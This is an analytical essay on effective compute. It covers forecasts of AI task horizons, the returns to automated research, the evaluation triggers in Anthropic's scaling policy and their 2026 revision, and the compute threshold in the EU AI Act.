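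This result requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95 per cent after they replaced physical compute with the compute-optimal amount for the same loss. The slope is about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

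One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay grows to seven years because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

The points for the largest models level off slightly, which could mean that γ falls with scale. Allowing for this increases the delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven. The AI Futures model instead assumes that each doubling gets easier. Data from two families of fairly small models isn't enough to tell which is right, and this disagreement probably affects the forecast date more than how algorithmic gains are counted.

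Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent. Adding AI researchers could change more, and recent evidence from Anthropic makes it harder to accept the assumption that only compute limits research. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up the company's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

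Outsiders can't check this properly. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thinks that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### The returns to research

If AI can do the research itself, software could in principle keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as much AI research labour on the same chips, and that labour is the only input. We can then replace *E* with *A* in the equation for algorithmic progress, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to

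$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The returns-to-research parameter is the ratio *r* = λ/β. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, leading to a software-driven intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, and progress slows.

Researchers estimate *r* from historical data by dividing the logarithmic growth of software efficiency by that of research input, so a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress gives a higher *r*. If research input has grown fourfold a year, algorithmic progress of threefold a year gives an *r* of ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79, and tenfold gives 1.66. The published rates therefore put *r* on both sides of 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, which is too close to 1 to be very informative.

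Chips also limit the explosion if researchers need them for experiments. In the version of the model with both inputs, labour has a weight α of about 0.67, again estimated for OpenAI. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, so an explosion requires α*r* > 1, which means an *r* above about 1.5. An *r* of 1.66 is high enough if the fourfold growth describes both inputs combined, but 0.95 is well below the threshold. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that experiments are the only input, which makes α zero and rules out an explosion.

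Correcting for scale-dependent improvements lowers *r*. Some past efficiency gains came from using an existing method in ever larger runs, and those gains would stop if compute stopped growing. By Forethought's figures, efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year along the growing compute frontier but only 1.9-fold a year at a constant 10^18 FLOP. With research input growing fourfold a year, *r* falls from 0.90 to 0.46. This correction is probably too large, because 10^18 FLOP is a tiny run, and a company with a fixed but enormous stock of chips would still get the large-scale benefit of any new invention.

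Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but measured progress has less than doubled in speed. This comparison gives a rough idea of how far research labour and progress can diverge. The staff may have overestimated their productivity, and the model is too new to have affected most of the measured period. A shortage of compute for experiments could also explain some of the gap.

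### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous abilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a comprehensive assessment was due when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. Either of two conditions was enough:

- the model's performance on automated tests in risky domains had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring;
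- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out ability had accumulated.

For the first condition, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mixture of data such as code and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

The second condition is based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no metric for improvements after pretraining. A new RL method could therefore produce a large gain the day after an assessment without triggering another for six months, although the official responsible for the policy could order one sooner.

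Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic did put a number on those improvements. One of its thresholds was AI that dramatically accelerates "effective scaling", defined as two years of average progress within one year. To express this as a number, Anthropic multiplied three yearly rates:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35$$

Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms add a factor of 2.8, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's "informal estimate" for post-training adds a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, or about 1,000-fold over two years, which became the threshold.

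If post-training multiplied effective compute by ten each year, the same calculation would give nearly 14,000. The difference would matter if somebody compared a new measurement that captures the full gain from RL with the old figure of 1,000. It wouldn't matter if Anthropic measured the past and the present in the same way, because "two years of progress in one" doesn't depend on the unit.

Compute and pretraining algorithms together grew 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12-fold, a year, so effective compute would have taken just under seven months to reach the fourfold trigger. On average, the two conditions gave almost the same schedule, and the effective-compute test mainly added protection against an unusually large jump in pretraining.

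### What the 2026 policy measures

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, mentions the fourfold trigger only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly" in either case.

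The threshold for accelerated progress remains, in a different form. Anthropic considers it met if it observes or expects twice the previous rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Effective compute appears only as an example in a footnote. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain from algorithms, the "effective scaleup" is 9-fold, and a year at twice the rate would bring 81-fold.

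Doubling the rate is a better criterion than a fixed multiplier. If a capability index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the slope cancels when we divide one rate of increase by another, so we don't need to know it. METR's 1.9 is such a ratio. With the policy's 9-fold baseline, it corresponds to 9^1.9, or about 65-fold a year, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to 27-fold to 470-fold. The ratio still depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

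In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing with the US securities regulator in which the company bases this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concludes with some uncertainty that this model does not by itself meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already passed this early-warning threshold.

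Crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to have an outside expert review any Risk Report from which it removes important information, but it doesn't force a pause. Under the older policy, crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a halt. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that one argument for the rewrite was that these consequences gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. An effective-compute trigger is open to the same problem, because the company chooses the tests and the baseline that determine the number.

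### The European threshold

The EU AI Act uses physical compute rather than effective compute. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

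The Act's preamble lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities whose compute counts toward the total. Epoch AI points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, left out synthetic data.

When lawmakers drafted the Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more of it usually meant a better model. A raw count is a worse guide now because it misses several kinds of gain:

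- Better algorithms raise performance without adding FLOP. If they improve threefold a year, a model just below the line in late 2026 has 27 times the effective compute of one just below it in late 2023. If they improve tenfold, it has 1,000 times as much.
- A FLOP of reasoning training counts the same as any other. Going from GPT-4o to o1 raised scores on GPQA Diamond from 48 to 77 per cent and on hard mathematics problems from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks this probably added less than a tenth to the compute.
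- Reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL, take compute to build and run. Epoch AI says that current rules ignore it, along with most of the teacher's compute in distillation.
- Tools and scaffolding add no training FLOP, yet Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model a much better programmer.

A raw count can also overstate ability, as it does for overtrained small models.

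These errors matter less if the threshold only has to pick out models for closer examination. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 50 times the threshold, so no plausible correction would move it below. The threshold is most likely to miss small models distilled from larger ones that the rules already cover. Epoch AI also lists practical advantages of using physical FLOP: developers roughly know the number before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it means the same thing at every company. A legal threshold in effective compute would need an official reference recipe and set of tests, and regulators would have to know about methods that companies keep secret.

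Epoch AI notes that if pretraining algorithms were the only thing changing, regulators could simply update the threshold from time to time. The Act lets the Commission do this to reflect better algorithms and hardware. To keep covering models of the same ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold by a factor of three or more each year, and the rules would apply to a growing number of developers. To cover only the most advanced models, it would instead have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year, as fast as the largest training runs grow.
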